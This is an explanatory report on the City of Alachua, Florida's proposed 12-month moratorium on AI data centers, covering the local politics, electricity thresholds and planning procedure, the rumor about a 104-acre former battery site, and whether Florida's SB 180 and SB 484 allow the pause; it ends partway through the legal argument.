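# The 12-month data center moratorium in Alachua, Florida

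## What Alachua voted on, and the background needed to follow it

On Monday, October 5, 2026, the City Commission of Alachua, a small city in north central Florida, voted for a 12-month moratorium on the development of AI data centers. A moratorium is a temporary legal pause on accepting, reviewing or approving applications for a kind of development, and this one would stop the city from even accepting new data center applications. Rodriguez-Escamilla (2026), in *Alachua City Commission approves first reading of 12-month moratorium on data centers*, reported that the vote was near-unanimous and came amid a backlash against large data centers in cities and counties across Florida. A Florida city ordinance ordinarily needs two votes, known as first and second reading, and is adopted only at the second. Alachua's charter requires at least two weeks between them, so on the morning of October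 6 the moratorium was still a proposal.

### The city, its commission and the county

Alachua is a short drive from Gainesville, the largest city in Alachua County and the home of the University of Florida. The state's Office of Economic and Demographic Research put Alachua's population at 11,353 on April 1, 2025, under 4 percent of the county's 298,485. The city covers about 36 square miles, so its small population leaves plenty of open land for developers.

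Under the City of Alachua's charter, an elected mayor and four commissioners make the city's laws and serve three-year terms. All five run citywide, according to the city's *City Commission* page, so none represents a particular neighborhood or site. The mayor chairs the meetings but has almost no administrative duties. The commission hires a city manager (Rodolfo Valladares in 2026) to handle administration, and he may speak at meetings but not vote. Commissioners may not give orders to the planners and other staff who work under the manager, so a commissioner who wants staff to draft a moratorium has to go through him.

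In autumn 2026 the mayor was Walter Welch, a pastor whose term runs to April 2028, according to the City of Alachua's *Meet the Commissioners* page. Commissioner Jacob Fletcher, whose term ends the same month, is a data engineer at the University of Florida, according to his City of Alachua profile. Jackson Youmas won his seat in April 2026. At the meeting where he took office, the commission chose Jennifer Ringersen over Fletcher as vice mayor by 3 votes to 2, according to Alachua County Today's *Youmas sworn in as commissioner, Ringersen named vice mayor in 3-2 vote* (2026). In September, Ringersen moved for a 12-month pause during which the city would issue no new permits to data center developers, according to The Independent Florida Alligator's *Alachua City Commission unofficially tables data center discussion* (2026).

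The fifth member, Shirley Green Brown, is a retired school speech-language pathologist who first joined the commission in 2012. Her current term ends in April 2027, according to her entry in the City of Alachua's *Meet the Commissioners*. City elections fall on the second Tuesday of April, so a pause that began in late 2026 would still be running when voters fill her seat. A new member may therefore be on the commission when it has to finish the permanent rules.

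The commission needs three members for a quorum, and by the charter's wording, two votes could pass a measure when only three members are present. If only two attend, they can only adjourn or compel the others to attend. The Independent Florida Alligator's *Alachua City Commission cancels second data center meeting* (2026) reported that on September 28 the mayor, the vice mayor and one commissioner were absent, and the city canceled a meeting on data centers and the budget.

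Alachua County is a separate government from the City of Alachua. Five county commissioners, whom voters elect to staggered four-year terms, set its policy under a county charter, according to Alachua County's *Form of Government* page. The city controls land use inside the city limits, and the county controls it on unincorporated land, which belongs to no city. Neither can pause applications on the other's territory. For example, when Flagler County, on Florida's Atlantic coast, approved a one-year moratorium for its unincorporated land, the ordinance did not cover the City of Palm Coast. One county commissioner said she would love to see the city join in, according to Observer Local News' *Flagler County approves one-year data center moratorium*.

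The boundary matters in Alachua because the 104-acre property rumored locally to be a data center site appears to straddle it. A homeowners' association officer told the city commission in May that two of the parcels are in the city and the rest are in the unincorporated county, according to Mainstreet Daily News' *Residents raise AI data center concerns in Alachua*. Residents who look up the rules can easily find the wrong government's. Alachua County (2026) has told the public that its current rules do not allow large-scale data centers, which is true of county land but does not apply inside the city.

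### What a data center is, and what 50 megawatts means

In 2026, Florida's legislature defined a data center as a facility that mainly contains equipment to process, store and transmit digital information, and Putnam County (2026), also in north Florida, repeats the definition in a paper. Read literally, the definition is very broad. WUSF (2026) reported that while Lakeland, a larger city in central Florida, was preparing a moratorium, its city attorney, Palmer Davis, told commissioners that City Hall probably had its own data center for its IT equipment.

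A second definition is therefore based on electricity use. A large-scale data center is a single location that has a data center and an expected monthly peak load of 50 megawatts or more. The peak is the highest average load over any 15 minutes, so a spike of a few seconds does not count. The load is a forecast because the developer has not yet built anything. Davis said that Lakeland had no customer of that size.

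The definition does not mention AI. Axios' *Pasco County weighs moratorium on AI data centers* (2026) describes large-scale centers as sprawling campuses that house thousands of servers for AI, cloud computing and data storage, and one campus may well do all three. A building designed for AI differs mainly in how much computing it fits into each room. Training and running large AI models takes racks of specialized processors, which draw several times the power of ordinary servers in the same floor space. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the building also needs more cooling, sometimes with water.

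These differences are hard to see from the outside, and developers can contest the label. The developer behind Project Swan, the proposal that set off Lakeland's moratorium, told commissioners, "It's not an AI data center," according to LkldNow's *Data center moratorium draws crowd and Lakeland revises hearing dates*. If a rule applied only to "AI data centers," every applicant would have reason to say the same. A threshold in megawatts is easier to check, but it exempts projects just below it.

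A megawatt is a million watts, or 1,000 kilowatts. It measures how fast a customer uses electricity, while a household bill shows the total used over a month, in kilowatt-hours. A typical Florida home, with its air conditioning, uses about 1,100 kilowatt-hours a month. Spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month, that is an average of about 1.5 kilowatts.

1,100 kilowatt-hours ÷ 730 hours ≈ 1.5 kilowatts for one home, on average

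50,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts ≈ 33,000 homes

One megawatt is the average draw of some 670 homes. At 2.5 people to a household, Alachua's 11,353 residents live in roughly 4,500 homes, so a data center running steadily at 50 megawatts would use about seven times as much electricity as all the homes in the city combined. The comparison is rough because the 50 megawatts in the state definition is a peak, and a center that reaches it once a month uses less on average. Homes have peaks too. If each drew 4 kilowatts on a hot afternoon, 50 megawatts would supply only 12,500 of them, which is still well over twice the number in Alachua.

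Some local governments measure buildings by floor area. Mattoon, Illinois, set the threshold for its September 2026 moratorium at 21,780 square feet, or half an acre, according to the City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Floor area is easy to check on a drawing but a poor guide to power use, because a dense AI hall can draw far more power than a larger building full of older equipment.

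### From the comprehensive plan to the permit

A developer who wants to build in a Florida city has to satisfy rules at more than one level. The highest is the comprehensive plan, a long-term document that sets the uses allowed in each area by giving every parcel a future land use category, such as agriculture or industrial. The land development regulations are the detailed local rules that carry out the plan, and they have to agree with it. They include zoning, which divides the land into districts and lists what owners may build in each. For a particular project, the developer then needs approval of a site plan, which shows where buildings, roads and drainage will go, and then building permits. State law limits what a city may write in its plan and regulations, chiefly through SB 180, a 2025 statute, and SB 484, a 2026 statute on data centers.

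If the plan and the zoning already allow a use, the developer needs only the project approvals, and the city judges the application by its existing rules. If they do not, the developer must first ask the city to change the plan, the zoning or both. In 2025, for example, the owners of Tomoka Hills, a 346-acre site in Alachua where they planned homes and businesses, applied separately for a new future land use designation and new zoning. Both applications went to the city's Planning & Zoning Board and then to the commission. In June the owners announced major changes to the plans, and the commission sent both applications back to staff in separate votes of 4-1 and 5-0 (Lightman, 2025, *Alachua City Commission delays Tomoka Hills zoning changes*). The applications then needed another neighborhood meeting, a new staff report and a new hearing before the board.

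Rules can also exclude a use by not listing it. When Alachua County adopted its plan and code, it did not list large-scale data centers in any zoning district. The code may allow an unlisted use that resembles a listed one, but the county reads it as excluding these centers because of their size, intensity, operating hours, traffic and demand on public services. A developer on county land would therefore need amendments to both the plan and the code. The plan amendment alone involves a planning commission hearing, a first county commission hearing to send the proposal to state agencies, their review, and a second county commission hearing to adopt it. An applicant could dispute county officials' interpretation that a data center doesn't resemble any listed use, most easily for a smaller one that looks much like a warehouse.

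A moratorium leaves the plan and the zoning as they are but stops applications from moving forward. Under a draft that a Florida county considered in July 2026, posted by the watershed group WWALS (2026), the county would not accept, review or approve a data center developer's request for a permit, development order, zoning change or site plan. Meanwhile, the county would hold workshops and hearings and amend its plan and regulations. Lakeland's moratorium took effect on August 3, 2026, the day of its final vote. It stops the city from accepting or reviewing applications from data centers and other businesses that expect to use at least 50 megawatts while staff write permanent rules, according to LkldNow's *Lakeland approves one-year moratorium on data centers* (2026).

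The exact list matters to an applicant because if a city keeps accepting applications and only withholds approval, a developer can get a project into the queue and later argue that the older rules apply to it. A city that accepts no applications keeps new projects out of the queue, but it still has to decide what to do about those already there. Alachua County's draft *Land Use Moratorium Ordinance* (2020), which would have paused permits, plan approvals and rezonings on land in one rural category, exempted preliminary development plans that applicants had submitted, and staff had found complete, by October 13, 2020. The city of Alachua may have had nothing to exempt. In mid-September 2026, its planning department denied rumors of an active data center application, according to Mainstreet Daily News' *Alachua City Commission* coverage.

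### A pause compared with a denial, a ban and a conditional rule

Legally, a moratorium delays projects without deciding whether to approve them, though supporters and opponents often talk about it as a way of turning data centers away. A denial is the city's decision on one application after reviewing it under the existing rules, and it has consequences for the applicant. A city planner said at the Tomoka Hills meeting that a denied applicant would lose the application fee and have to wait a year to resubmit. North Port, in southwest Florida, was considering a proposal for an 896,000-square-foot data center when its commission voted 4-1 on first reading for an 18-month moratorium. *North Port Advances 18-Month Data Center Moratorium* (Doleatto, 2026) reports that the ordinance would freeze final approval of that project along with new applications. It would not reject the project, and the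 developer could resume once the freeze ended.

A ban is a permanent change to the plan or the zoning, and a local government has to adopt it as such. On May 5, 2026, the commissioners of Bulloch County, Georgia, extended their data center moratorium to the end of the year and then, in a separate vote, agreed 5-0 to start work on a zoning amendment that would ban data centers, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Commissioners extend both moratoriums, step toward outright ban on data centers* (2026). One speaker at the hearing supported the extension so that the county could study the issue, but did not ask for a ban.

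A moratorium can lead to a permanent ban, and some advocates see that as one of its uses. *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites Groton, Connecticut. The town paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year, then permanently banned only those larger than 12,500. The institute recommends that a moratorium last at least 180 days to allow time to notify and involve residents. Alachua's 12 months is about twice that minimum. But a moratorium doesn't itself create permanent rules. If Alachua's expired with the plan and zoning unchanged, the old rules would take effect again and a developer could apply the next day.

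A conditional rule is permanent too, but it allows a data center if the developer meets stated requirements, for example on noise, water or distance from homes. How much it restrains developers depends on whether those requirements are firm. Alachua had draft language of this kind in September 2026, and Sierra Club's *If Alachua Doesn’t Ban Data Centers, It Is Opening the Door* (2026) criticized it for leaving too much optional. According to the group, the draft said the city "may" require renewable energy, where the group wanted "must", and had no firm rule that the company pay for infrastructure upgrades. The draft capped floor area at a quarter of the property's area, which limits the size of the building but not how many megawatts it can use. Sierra Club wanted the plan to bar large-scale data centers from every land use category instead. Its reading of the draft reflects its campaign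 for a ban, but its point about floor area is sound, because the cap would still permit more than a million square feet of building on a 100-acre site, which is larger than the project in North Port.

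## How the demand for a pause reached the commission

The campaign for a moratorium in Alachua began with a real estate advertisement. On February 13, 2026, Eric Ligman, a commercial real estate agent, listed 104 acres on U.S. Highway 441 as a "high megawatt data center development site." Mainstreet Daily News traced the local rumors to that listing. The land, a former Energizer battery plant site, is just east of the San Felasco Tech City business campus and near the Turkey Creek residential community.

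### A property with a new label

By then the property had been for sale for two and a half years, since July 13, 2023, according to the commercial property site LoopNet (2023). An earlier advertisement, TheBrokerList's *Former Energizer Manufactory Campus*, pitched it to large manufacturers. By early December 2025, TheBrokerList was advertising the electricity supply in the title, *Industrial Campus with 27 Megawatts-North Central Florida*, and listed the price as $11.75 million.

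The February version of the listing, TheBrokerList's *Data Center Development Site*, had a new title and no price, but it kept the old description aimed at manufacturers, which advertised high ceilings, loading docks and natural gas. The description did not mention fiber-optic lines or cooling water, which a data center developer would want to know about.

By May, Ligman had renamed the property an "industrial redevelopment opportunity," though the web address still contained the data center label. A version of Crexi's *Industrial Redevelopment Opportunity* from about June shows a price of $16.5 million, 40 percent more than in December. The 12 buildings totaled 282,597 square feet and were 13 percent occupied. The same page advertises "27 Megawatts now," up to 57 megawatts, and a substation on the site.

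A 57-megawatt data center would count as large-scale under Florida law, but a 27-megawatt one would not, because the threshold is 50 megawatts. Yet 27 megawatts is the average draw of about 18,000 homes, at 1.5 kilowatts each, which is roughly four times as many homes as Alachua has. Both megawatt figures come from a broker, and the listing does not name a utility that has agreed to supply the additional 30 megawatts.

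A label like this is evidence of what a seller hopes to attract, but it doesn't show that a buyer exists. Ligman did not answer a request for comment from WCJB, a Gainesville television station. Still, a data center company might well look for a substation and the prospect of 57 megawatts, so residents had some reason to take the February title seriously.

Many went further and treated the data center as a project already under way. On May 13 a Turkey Creek resident started a petition against "the proposed construction of an AI data center just 0.3 miles from here." The petition, Portwine's *Stop the construction of AI data center near Turkey Creek* (2026), had 1,260 signatures within weeks, though signers did not have to live in the city. The main concern was home values, followed by noise, health, water and utility bills. Another petition, *Stop Data Center Installation near San Felasco*,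 had 371 signatures. It also called the center "proposed" and cited marketing that emphasized the site's electrical capacity and water.

Portwine's petition listed three county commissioners as its decision makers, and the other petition listed the governor, the lieutenant governor and the state agriculture commissioner. Neither listed the city commission. If the site is in the city, none of the listed officials could approve or refuse a building there.

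County commissioners had already heard a proposal on May 12 that would bar a data center from another site, 260 acres next to a waste transfer station in the northeast of the county. The proposed land-use rules would allow industrial and waste-related uses there, according to Alachua County's *Highlights from the May 12, 2026 County Commission Meeting* (2026).

### The meeting on May 18

The city and county commissions had planned to discuss data centers at a joint meeting on May 18. The county asked to reschedule so that more of its members could attend, and the city commission met alone. With data centers off the agenda, residents raised the topic during public comment. WCJB reported that dozens of people spoke for hours, while Mainstreet Daily News counted more than a dozen speakers. Saive (2026) reposted WCJB's report to a local discussion group under the title *RUMOR OF A DATA CENTER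 IN THE CITY OF ALACHUA, FL DEBUNKED*. The word "debunked" is Saive's own, as WCJB reported that a listing's name had changed but did not conclude that the rumor was false.

Tiffany Cole, who lives near the site, told WCJB that a $200,000 house next to a data center would probably be very hard to sell, and she worried about noise. Dan Rittenhouse, vice president of the Turkey Creek Homeowners Association, works for a technology company that relies on data centers. He said they can bring real economic benefits, but he was concerned about the long-term demand on the city's infrastructure, including its water supply. He estimated that a first building would use 1 million to 1.5 million gallons a day, and the site has room for more buildings.

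Tamara Robbins, a city resident, asked the city to adopt a moratorium in accordance with SB 180, the 2025 state law that restricts new local land-use rules. Commissioner Jacob Fletcher thought the same law left the city unable to act. The city had joined a lawsuit against SB 180 the previous September. Scott Walker, the city attorney, told the meeting to prepare for further changes in state law on July 1. A reader commenting on the Mainstreet Daily News article asked whether commissioners knew about SB 484, the data center law due to take effect that day.

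City Manager Rodolfo Valladares said the city had received no application or proposal for a data center on the site. He added that one would require working with the county.

Mayor Walter Welch wanted to move the meeting along and discouraged more people from speaking, saying he had the right to run it as he wished. Fletcher disagreed and encouraged residents to speak, though he doubted the city could do much. Commissioners planned to discuss data centers the next evening at a workshop called Alachua 2050, but they had no new date for the joint meeting with the county.

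That meeting mattered because the city and the county disagreed about which of them had jurisdiction over the site. Rittenhouse said only two of its parcels were in the city. Anna Prizzia, a county commissioner, had written to the city commission and to worried residents that the site was in the city and therefore under the city's jurisdiction. She promised that the county would watch closely and hoped the city would be "diligent in protecting our resources." She also wrote that the county was preparing language to restrict or prohibit resource-intensive facilities on land under its own jurisdiction.

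The land's history gives Rittenhouse some support. The old battery site covered nearly 150 acres, about half of it reportedly contaminated, and its cleanup dated back to the 1970s. In a March vote, apparently in 2012, the city annexed four parcels there, totaling about 10 acres, according to Alachua County Today's *Alachua annexes portion of former battery manufacturing site*. It left three others on hold because officials feared legal liability if contamination turned up later. These included Phoenix Commercial Park, whose owners insisted that their land was clean. Mainstreet Daily News gives the same name to the rumored data center site.

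If the city never completed that annexation, much of the 104 acres is still unincorporated county land, which a city moratorium would not cover. The county's own rules would apply instead, and Alachua County reads them as excluding large-scale data centers. An official drafting a pause with this site in mind should first compare the two parcel numbers in Crexi's listing, 05855-000-000 and 05858-001-000, with the county property appraiser's map and the current city limits.

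### A motion, two headlines and a canceled meeting

Over the summer the debate widened from one property to the whole city. Alachua was updating its comprehensive plan, and the draft would have allowed data centers on industrial land. Sierra Club urged residents to attend the Planning & Zoning Board's meeting on September 8 and ask the board to recommend taking data centers out of the industrial category. A moratorium fell between the permanent ban Sierra Club wanted and what the city's draft would have allowed.

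Vice Mayor Jennifer Ringersen proposed a 12-month pause on September 14, at the start of the commission's discussion of data centers. The Independent Florida Alligator, the student-run newspaper in Gainesville, reported that a passionate discussion turned into chaos, as the mayor abruptly killed the motion and commissioners were at odds. The newspaper wrote in its headline that the commission had "unofficially" tabled the matter. A commission ordinarily votes to table a motion, which sets it aside without a decision.

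Mainstreet Daily News (2026) gave a very different impression with its September 15 headline, "Alachua to draft 12-month moratorium for AI data centers." A resident who read only one of the two papers could have thought either that the pause would not happen or that it was coming, depending on the paper.

Both accounts can be right, because commissioners could have let Ringersen's motion die without a vote on September 14 and still left the meeting with an understanding that staff would draft a moratorium. The motion could not have imposed one that night. Stopping applications takes an ordinance, which must be written and read twice, so the most commissioners could do was ask for a draft. Later events fit this explanation. Data centers were among the matters awaiting decision on September 28, and by October 5 the commission had a 12-month moratorium ready for the first-reading vote that Rodriguez-Escamilla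 reported, so someone had written the ordinance within three weeks of the September 14 meeting.

The headlines do not establish who gave the instruction or whether the commission voted on it. The place to check is the September 14 minutes. Only a formal vote would show that a majority wanted a draft, since an informal understanding would mean only that nobody stopped it. The difference has little effect on the ordinance, whose passage depends on two separate votes, but it matters to a resident who wants to know how each commissioner acted before the issue became popular.

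In mid-September, the planning department denied that any application was active. This was the city's second denial in four months, after the city manager's in May. Neither denial covers private conversations between a landowner and a possible buyer, which a city may not know about.

On September 28 the city canceled a commission meeting because three of the five members were absent. The Independent Florida Alligator reported that the cancellation was abrupt and also delayed the city budget, and its photographer found residents who had come for the meeting gathered outside City Hall. The absences were probably not an attempt to avoid the moratorium, because Ringersen, who had proposed it, was one of the three, and the budget was at least as pressing, with Florida cities beginning their fiscal year on October 1. The commission took up the moratorium a week later.

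### Acting before anyone applies

By the end of September, nobody had publicly named a buyer or a developer for the 104 acres. The commission was considering a citywide restriction because an advertisement, which the agent had since reworded, had caused alarm.

Other Florida governments had started from similarly thin evidence. In September 2025, the energy company NextNRG announced a lease option on 1,600 acres in Nassau County, in the state's northeast corner. It described part of the land as "ideal" for a hyperscale (very large) data center but did not say where the land was. According to Jax Daily Record's *Nassau County data center moratorium advances*, the announcement prompted speculation and concern among residents, and by April 27, 2026, county commissioners had a draft 12-month moratorium before them. Putnam County received a letter requesting a pause before any application arrived.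 The letter cited a parcel listed for sale, as Alachua's residents had.

Supporters of moving early mainly argue for acting before developers submit proposals. Ann Taylor, a commissioner in St. Johns County, south of Jacksonville, urged her colleagues to do so in both May and June. On June 16 they agreed unanimously to discuss a one-year moratorium at a later meeting, according to Jacksonville Today's *St. Johns County is latest to consider moratorium on data centers* (2026).

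Commissioners in DeSoto County, in southwest Florida, approved a moratorium only after developers had filed rezoning applications, and the pause does not stop those applications. One proposed project would occupy the site of a decommissioned power plant. Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto County approves data center moratorium* quotes Commissioner J.C. Deriso lamenting that the commission had lost trust over the data center issue. A city with no pending applications doesn't have to choose between exempting a project that residents oppose and fighting an applicant who has already spent money on plans.

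The Sierra Club's argument for deciding early is mainly about the comprehensive plan. Once the plan lists data centers as an allowed use, the group argues, the debate shifts to where they should go and under what conditions, and the city can no longer ask whether it wants them at all. This is a good point in Alachua's case because the city was already revising its plan. The draft language was a reason for a pause even if the rumor about the battery site was baseless.

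One objection is that a pause is unnecessary where existing rules already keep data centers out. Tallahassee's city commission rejected a moratorium 3-2 on roughly this ground. According to WTXL's *Leon County moves to pause large-scale data centers*, City Manager Reese Goad told commissioners that data centers "cannot exist in Tallahassee today" under the city's plan and land-use ordinances. Commissioner Jeremy Matlow, who had proposed the pause, said that was "just incorrect." Their disagreement weakens the objection, because a developer's lawyer could also argue that the code allows data centers. The objection is stronger on Alachua County's land, where the county has published its interpretation, than in the city, whose draft plan pointed toward allowing data centers.

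A pause may also turn away business. In Alachua that loss was hypothetical, since no company had publicly offered to build anything. The harm to the owner of the battery site is clearer. The mostly empty property had been on the market for about three years, and a moratorium would make it much less attractive for a year to the buyers the February listing was meant to attract. Manufacturers could still buy it, though none had since 2023.

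Marion County, which includes Ocala, also had no pending application when its planning commission considered a proposed 12-month pause on August 31, and supporters could present the pause as a precaution. 352today (2026) reported a long line of speakers in favor, some in matching "No Data Centers" shirts. The commission voted to recommend the freeze, which would also cover cryptocurrency mining. The hearing also included a warning against treating all data centers alike, which is especially relevant to a pause based on a rumor. Without an application to examine, a city can't tailor its restriction to the size, cooling system or location of an actual project, so it is likely to write a broad restriction that also covers buildings nobody was worried about.

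A 12-month pause adopted before any developer appears still ends on schedule, so a patient company could wait for it to end. In the meantime, SB 180 gives opponents a possible ground for a lawsuit. To address the first problem, the Putnam letter called for work to begin at once. It proposed a pause that the county could renew once, for 12 months in total, and a nine-member fact-finding committee whose members had no active industry contracts. The seats would go to people such as a county commissioner, a planner, a public works official to advise on water, and a representative of the electric utilities to advise on how much load the grid could carry.

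## Checking that state law allows the pause

In May, Tamara Robbins asked Alachua for a moratorium that complied with SB 180, while Commissioner Jacob Fletcher thought SB 180 prevented the city from acting. Neither was clearly wrong, because SB 180 restricts new local land-use rules until October 2027, SB 484 preserves local authority over the largest electricity users, and SB 484, the newer law, does not refer to SB 180. A city attorney has to establish that the city has the power to pause applications, then determine whether SB 180 removes that power and whether SB 484 protects it. The pause must also meet the standards that courts apply to any moratorium.

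### The city's power to regulate land

Florida cities have home rule, so they do not need specific permission from the state for each thing they do. Under Article VIII of the Florida Constitution, a city may exercise any power for municipal purposes "except as otherwise provided by law." Chapter 166 of the Florida Statutes implements this by letting a city legislate on almost any subject the state legislature can, unless the constitution or a state law reserves that subject for another government.

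Chapter 163 also imposes duties through its Community Planning Act, which requires every city to have a comprehensive plan and land development regulations. Florida courts have accepted that a city with the power to write these rules may also pause applications while it rewrites them. Although Alachua therefore doesn't need a statute authorizing moratoriums, it needs to confirm that no statute forbids this one.

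### What SB 180 forbids

SB 180 is mostly about hurricanes. Much of it deals with shelters, debris and construction cranes, and the restrictions on land use come near the end, in section 28. The text in Laws of Florida's *Ch. 2025-190* (2025) bars a city from proposing or adopting any of the following:

- a "moratorium on construction, reconstruction, or redevelopment of any property damaged by such hurricanes";
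- "more restrictive or burdensome amendments to its comprehensive plan or land development regulations";
- "more restrictive or burdensome procedures" for reviewing or approving a site plan, development permit or development order.

Section 28 covers every county in the federal disaster declarations for the 2024 hurricanes Debby, Helene and Milton, along with the cities inside those counties. The declarations included every county in Florida, according to *Local community planning has a double standard in Florida* (Busch, 2026), an opinion piece from the planning group 1000 Friends of Florida. The law therefore applies to Alachua even if the storms did no damage there.

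The restrictions apply retroactively from August 1, 2024, and cover anything a city proposes or adopts before October 1, 2027. A rule that violates them is void from the start, so an unlawful pause adopted in October 2026 would not become valid in October 2027.

Only the first prohibition mentions moratoriums, but it is the easiest for Alachua to satisfy because it protects only storm-damaged property, which the city could exempt from the pause. The other two prohibitions are not limited to such property, and Chapter 163 defines land development regulations as ordinances that regulate any aspect of development. A developer who could apply before the pause but not during it could fairly argue that the rules have become more burdensome.

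The city's best answer is that the legislature dealt with moratoriums separately. If the broader prohibitions already covered every moratorium, the legislature would have had no reason to write a separate ban on moratoriums for damaged property. The city could add that a pause does not change the plan or zoning. Both arguments are reasonable, but a judge might conclude that the legislature only wanted to be doubly sure that moratoriums would not block rebuilding after storms.

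Developers have already used the broader prohibitions successfully. In February 2025, Miami Beach began requiring some hotel projects to get an extra approval from its city commission. Madrid, Sellers and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Florida's 2025 Emergencies Law Sped Up Hotel Approval on Miami Beach* how a client of their law firm used SB 180 to skip that step and go straight to the design review board. A pause that stops review altogether is more burdensome than an extra approval requirement.

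In August 2026, Judge Sandra Upchurch ruled that Palm Coast had illegally doubled some of its impact fees, the charges developers pay toward services such as roads and parks (FlaglerLive, *Judge Rules Palm Coast's Doubling of Impact Fees Illegal*, 2026). She treated the fees as a land development regulation, according to 93.1 Coast Country's *Judge Rules Against Palm Coast’s 2025 Impact Fee Increases* (2026). This matters for Alachua because if a fee schedule counts as such a regulation, an ordinance that stops applications probably does too. However, a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and Palm Coast was considering an appeal.

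Some city attorneys read the law even more broadly. In Bunnell, near Palm Coast, Paul Waters told commissioners that they could no longer hold workshops on large projects, FlaglerLive reported. The law forbids proposing stricter rules but not discussing a project, so the text does not support his reading. Because the law uses the word "propose," however, an opponent of Alachua's pause could object before the second reading.

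### Who could sue, and what they could win

Anyone who lives or owns a business in the city may sue under section 28, even if they are not a developer and do not own the land in question. Once the complaint shows a violation, the plaintiff has a right to a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the city from enforcing the pause while the case continues. In most lawsuits, a plaintiff would also have to show that waiting would cause irreparable harm, but section 28 does not require this. A plaintiff who wins can also recover attorney fees, while the section does not give the city a right to recover its fees if it wins.

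The city can avoid paying those fees by withdrawing or repealing the moratorium after it receives written notice. It has 14 days to withdraw a proposed moratorium. If the commission has already adopted the moratorium, the city has 14 days to announce that it intends to repeal it and another 14 to do so. Alachua's charter requires two weeks between readings, so the first reading of a repeal ordinance would have to take place no later than the day of that announcement. An official who receives a notice should put the repeal on an agenda immediately, even if the commission has not decided whether to defend the moratorium.

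SB 180 also created section 252.422, a restriction with no end date. For one year after a hurricane makes landfall, a local government in the affected area may not propose or adopt a moratorium on construction on any property, damaged or not. A county and its cities are in the affected area if the county is included in a federal disaster declaration and at least partly within 100 miles of the hurricane's track. Any person may sue under this section after giving 14 days' notice.

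Before the second reading, Alachua's attorney should check whether a 2026 hurricane has triggered this rule for Alachua County. October is still hurricane season, so a storm could also trigger it between the two votes.

### The lawsuit and the failed amendment

Alachua was already asking a court to strike down SB 180. It is one of 25 cities and counties that sued in Leon County, according to Alachua Chronicle's *City of Alachua joins 24 other municipalities and counties in lawsuit*. Their September 29, 2025 complaint, Weiss Serota Helfman Cole & Bierman's *SB 180 Complaint For Declaratory Relief* (2025), argues, among other things, that SB 180 intrudes on home rule, conflicts with the Community Planning Act and imposes unfunded costs on local governments.

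The case has gone badly for the local governments so far. Kam's *Judge Refuses to Halt Growth Law* reports that in December 2025, Judge Angela Dempsey refused to block the law but let the challenge proceed. Hoodline's *Tallahassee Judge Guts Challenge to Florida Growth Law, but Fight Rages On* (2026) reports that she dismissed most of the main complaint on March 31, 2026. Madrid and colleagues explain that the cities and counties lacked standing, the legal right to bring a claim, for every claim except the one about the unfunded mandate.

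That remaining claim could still help Alachua, because the Florida Constitution excuses local governments from some unfunded state mandates. But at the end of July 2026, the case was pending and SB 180 remained in force. In a press release about the lawsuit, Alachua's lawyers also described SB 180 as "effectively freezing" local land-use rules, and a developer challenging the moratorium could quote that description against the city.

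1000 Friends of Florida filed its own lawsuit, alleging that the state's Department of Commerce had used SB 180 to reject comprehensive plan amendments affecting the group's members in Brevard, Manatee, St. Johns and Orange counties (WFSU, 2025). A city therefore faces risk from the state as well as from private lawsuits, at least when it amends its plan.

SB 840 could have settled the matter in 2026 by ending the statewide freeze in July and limiting future restrictions to rebuilding after hurricanes. The bill passed the Senate unanimously, but according to Busch, the House never gave it a hearing. In May, City Attorney Scott Walker correctly told Alachua to expect changes in state law on July 1, but those changes came from the data center law and did not alter the text of SB 180.

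### What SB 484 preserves

SB 484 passed the House 92-16 and, in its final form, the Senate 31-6. Governor Ron DeSantis approved it on May 7, 2026, and it became Chapter 2026-65 the next day, according to the bill history in Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 484* (2026). Most of the law concerns electricity costs and water permits, but section 163.326, which it adds to the planning statutes, is the part that matters for a moratorium.

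The Florida Legislature's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026) provides that local governments "shall maintain the authority" to exercise the land planning and regulation powers and responsibilities "granted by law with respect to large load customers." An introductory finding describes the special demands that data centers and similar users place on an area. The legislature intended that these demands "shall be addressed through local comprehensive planning and land development regulations."

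Section 163.326 took effect as soon as the bill became law, so it was already in force when residents filled the May 18 meeting. Most of the law took effect on July 1, when people in Alachua had expected it to start.

A large load customer is one that meets the same 50-megawatt threshold as a large-scale data center. The tenants of a shared data center count together, so a landlord can't get below the threshold by dividing the building among several companies. A company with several smaller sites does not have to add them up. The definition also covers large electricity users other than data centers, such as steel mills. It took effect on July 1, so all the relevant text was in force when Alachua voted in October.

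### Does the new law override the old one?

Two days before DeSantis signed SB 484, WUSF's *Pinellas commissioner seeks to block data centers despite state law* (2026) reported that SB 180 made a county ban on data centers impossible. After the signing, FOX 35 Orlando's *DeSantis signs bill regulating costs, water use tied to large-scale data centers* reported that Pinellas County was waiting for legal opinions on whether the new law had changed that.

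The case that SB 484 allows a pause goes like this:

1. SB 484 is newer than SB 180, and courts generally prefer the later of two conflicting laws.
2. It deals specifically with large load customers, while SB 180 covers development in general. Courts usually let a specific law control its own subject.
3. The legislature intended local governments to address these projects through planning and regulation. They could hardly do so if they could not adopt any stricter rule until October 2027.
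4. A temporary pause is an ordinary use of the power to regulate land.
5. A city may therefore pause applications from large load customers despite SB 180.

Palm Beach County relied on a version of this argument when it prepared a one-year pause. Its *ULDC Revisions Staff Report* (2026) concluded that the pause would not conflict with SB 180 because the legislature had adopted SB 484 later, but cited no court decision for this. As precautions, the county also copied the 50-megawatt definition from state law and exempted property damaged by the three hurricanes. The text from Walton County, in the Florida Panhandle, goes further and cites Chapter 2026-65 as specific authority for an ordinance banning data centers.

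DeSantis similarly said that local governments "maintain the authority to reject data center development in their communities," according to the Florida Municipal Electric Association's *Governor Ron DeSantis Signs Law to Protect Floridians from Subsidizing Data Centers*. The law firm Bilzin Sumberg also concluded in *What Florida's New Data Center Law Means* (2026) that local governments keep the power to deny large projects. Neither statement settles the conflict, because a city can deny a project under its existing rules without adopting a stricter one.

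The case against the pause starts from the words "maintain" and "granted by law":

1. To maintain an authority is to keep what one already has.
2. When SB 484 passed, SB 180 had already taken away the power to adopt more restrictive rules before October 2027.
3. SB 484 does not repeal SB 180, and section 163.326 lacks the usual word for overriding another law, "notwithstanding," which the legislature did use in the bill's section on water permits. Courts are reluctant to find a repeal that the legislature did not write.
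4. Section 163.326 still has a purpose without overriding anything. It prevents a developer from arguing that the new state rules on electricity and water replace local zoning.
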